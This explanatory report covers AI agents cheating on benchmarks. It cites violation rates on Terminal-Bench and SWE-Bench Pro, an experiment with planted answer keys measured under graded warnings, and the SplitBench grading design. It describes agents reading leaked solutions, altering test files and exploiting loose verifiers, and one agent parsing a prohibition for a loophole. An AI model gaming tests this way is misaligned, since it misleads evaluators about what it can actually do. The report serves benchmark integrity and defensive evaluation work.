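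The corrected counts aren't reliable estimates of ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. The models also ran with different settings, including internet access. These runs are also separate from those behind the public leaderboard. Opus 4.8 passed 94% of the Terminal-Bench tasks here, but its official score is 78.9%.

On Agents' Last Exam, 17 of the 29 unearned passes did not meet the standard for a violation. Weak verifiers probably explain many of these, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the benchmark's grading is often too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, 22 of the 28 unearned passes were violations, and half of those violations came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

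The judges may have made mistakes, and the test of their accuracy was small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories and agreed on 31 when choosing among the three categories. The judges matched the researchers' label in all 31 cases, but this is little evidence of their accuracy on harder ones, like the eight on which the researchers disagreed.

The same study found far more violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents modify existing software. Many of its tasks left the reference solution where an agent could find it. On tasks that all the compared models from the same company had passed, the share with a violation was 24% for Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5, and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

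Newer models had much lower violation rates, with 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues note that the solutions may have been harder to reach in the later runs, so they don't credit the drop to better behaviour. Scores fell too, but a lower score can be more accurate. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks used to compare the earlier models, and Fable 5 had passed 12 of those 13 through a violation.

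The researchers also repaired three tasks and tested the repairs with new runs. One repair blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material, so replaying the agent's recorded actions no longer worked. But another copy of the material remained in the task's files, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. Maintainers therefore need to run agents on the repaired task, because replaying the recorded actions tests only the old route.

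Rerunning models after a task is repaired also shows whether the task is still possible. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, models were supposed to reconstruct a description of a robot from its parts, but three passed by downloading an existing description. The repair cut off internet access, and each model then had three more attempts. Fable 5 passed once by working out the geometry itself, and the other eight attempts failed.

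*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) checks recorded passes against four conditions. Rerunning the benchmark's grader must give the same result, and the trajectory must show where the answer came from. The agent's final report must not contain a serious false claim, and the result must stay in the same range (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. Of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, 19 (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes did.

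These shares greatly underestimate how many passes were earned, because an honest pass doesn't count if the agent fails the same task in any of the five runs or if the researchers can't rerun the grader. Unstable results were the main reason for rejecting passes on Terminal-Bench, so the low figure there is better evidence of the risk of relying on a single run than of cheating.

### What agents do with a planted answer key

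Reviewers of ordinary runs have to infer from the record whether an agent took a shortcut. To make this easier to detect, Efroni's team planted a shortcut in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their version, Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests to the agent's computer, and software records every time an agent opens one of these files.

Five models attempted each task under five conditions. In the first, they received only the usual instruction. The other four added a warning. The mildest was a general request to avoid unintended solutions, and the strictest named the folder and banned reading it. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

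| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | There may be a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

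For every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning reduced access by roughly half, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated it. Efroni's team considers the general warning the most realistic condition, since a benchmark's maintainers can't name a leak they don't know about. Terminal-Bench 3.0 relies on a similar instruction not to look for solutions. Judging by these results, such an instruction helps but leaves a substantial risk if the agent can access a solution.

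The first column is weak evidence of cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, and an agent might open them while looking around its workspace. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, which fits this explanation. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The last two columns are clearer evidence because the agents had received a direct prohibition. Even so, one GLM-5.2 agent considered whether a ban on reading the files still allowed it to run them.

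The rates don't measure how many passes on the ordinary benchmark are unearned, because that benchmark has no folder of planted files. They count every run in which the agent accessed those files, even if it didn't use them or didn't pass, and they leave out all other shortcuts. With no warning, Opus 5 opened the planted files in 31% of runs, but Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of its 80 passes on the ordinary tasks were unearned.

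How often a model cheats also depends on the test. Efroni's team gave four of the models two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. The models passed 78% to 100% of its tasks. In EvilGenie, which uses programming tasks, they cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, so a ranking based on one way of cheating may not hold for another.

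### Keeping answers away from the agent's code

Warnings against cheating work only if the agent obeys them, but a benchmark's design can make some kinds of cheating impossible. Terminal-Bench 3.0 moved its tests to a separate container, which protects them from anything the agent does while it works. But if the task is to write a program, the tests have to run that program, which may then be able to interfere with them.

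Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench addresses this by separating running the tests from judging the results. In an invented example, the agent has to write a program that exports the Costs sheet of any workbook as a CSV file.

1. The agent writes the program and stops, and SplitBench copies the files it changed.
2. SplitBench puts these files in a fresh container and runs the program on a test workbook.
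3. A grader outside the container receives the resulting CSV and compares it with the expected one.

The expected CSV never enters the container. If the program printed a message that all the tests had passed, the grader would treat the message as an incorrect CSV.

Claude Opus 5.5 converted existing tasks to this format for a median cost of about $10 each. It succeeded with 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Many of the others needed something that copied files can't capture, such as a running server.

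The researchers then had two agents attempt the converted tasks in the ordinary way and graded the same finished work with both SplitBench and the original verifier. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original verifier had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added tests of its own. The last disagreement came from a program whose behaviour varied from run to run.

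This high agreement suggests that interference with grading rarely changed the verdict when agents were simply trying to do the task. It doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because SplitBench uses the same tests as the original. If a test is too loose, both graders will usually make the same mistake.

An experiment with agents told to cheat confirms that loose tests remain a problem. Opus 5.5 tried to pass each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the grading code but not the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the other 307, SplitBench rejected 243 and accepted 64.

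Of the 64 successful attempts, 47 succeeded because of weak tests in the original benchmarks, on 34 tasks. One of these tests checks for the right number anywhere in a file, much like WebArena's required-phrases check. Another 12 attempts relied on answers that were already public. In three, the agent's code produced acceptable results without the feature the task asked for, and the last two exploited mistakes in the conversion. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench's own design.

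Houlamy and colleagues also report that the original verifiers accepted 230 of 429 attacks written during the conversion, while SplitBench accepted none. The team admitted a converted task only after it rejected all its attacks, so the second figure is limited evidence of SplitBench's reliability. The 64 successes in the later experiment are better evidence of what still gets past its checks.

SplitBench doesn't yet cover benchmarks like OSWorld. Many desktop tasks end with a change to a running system, such as an open program or a browser setting, and copying the agent's files to a clean machine would lose part of the result.
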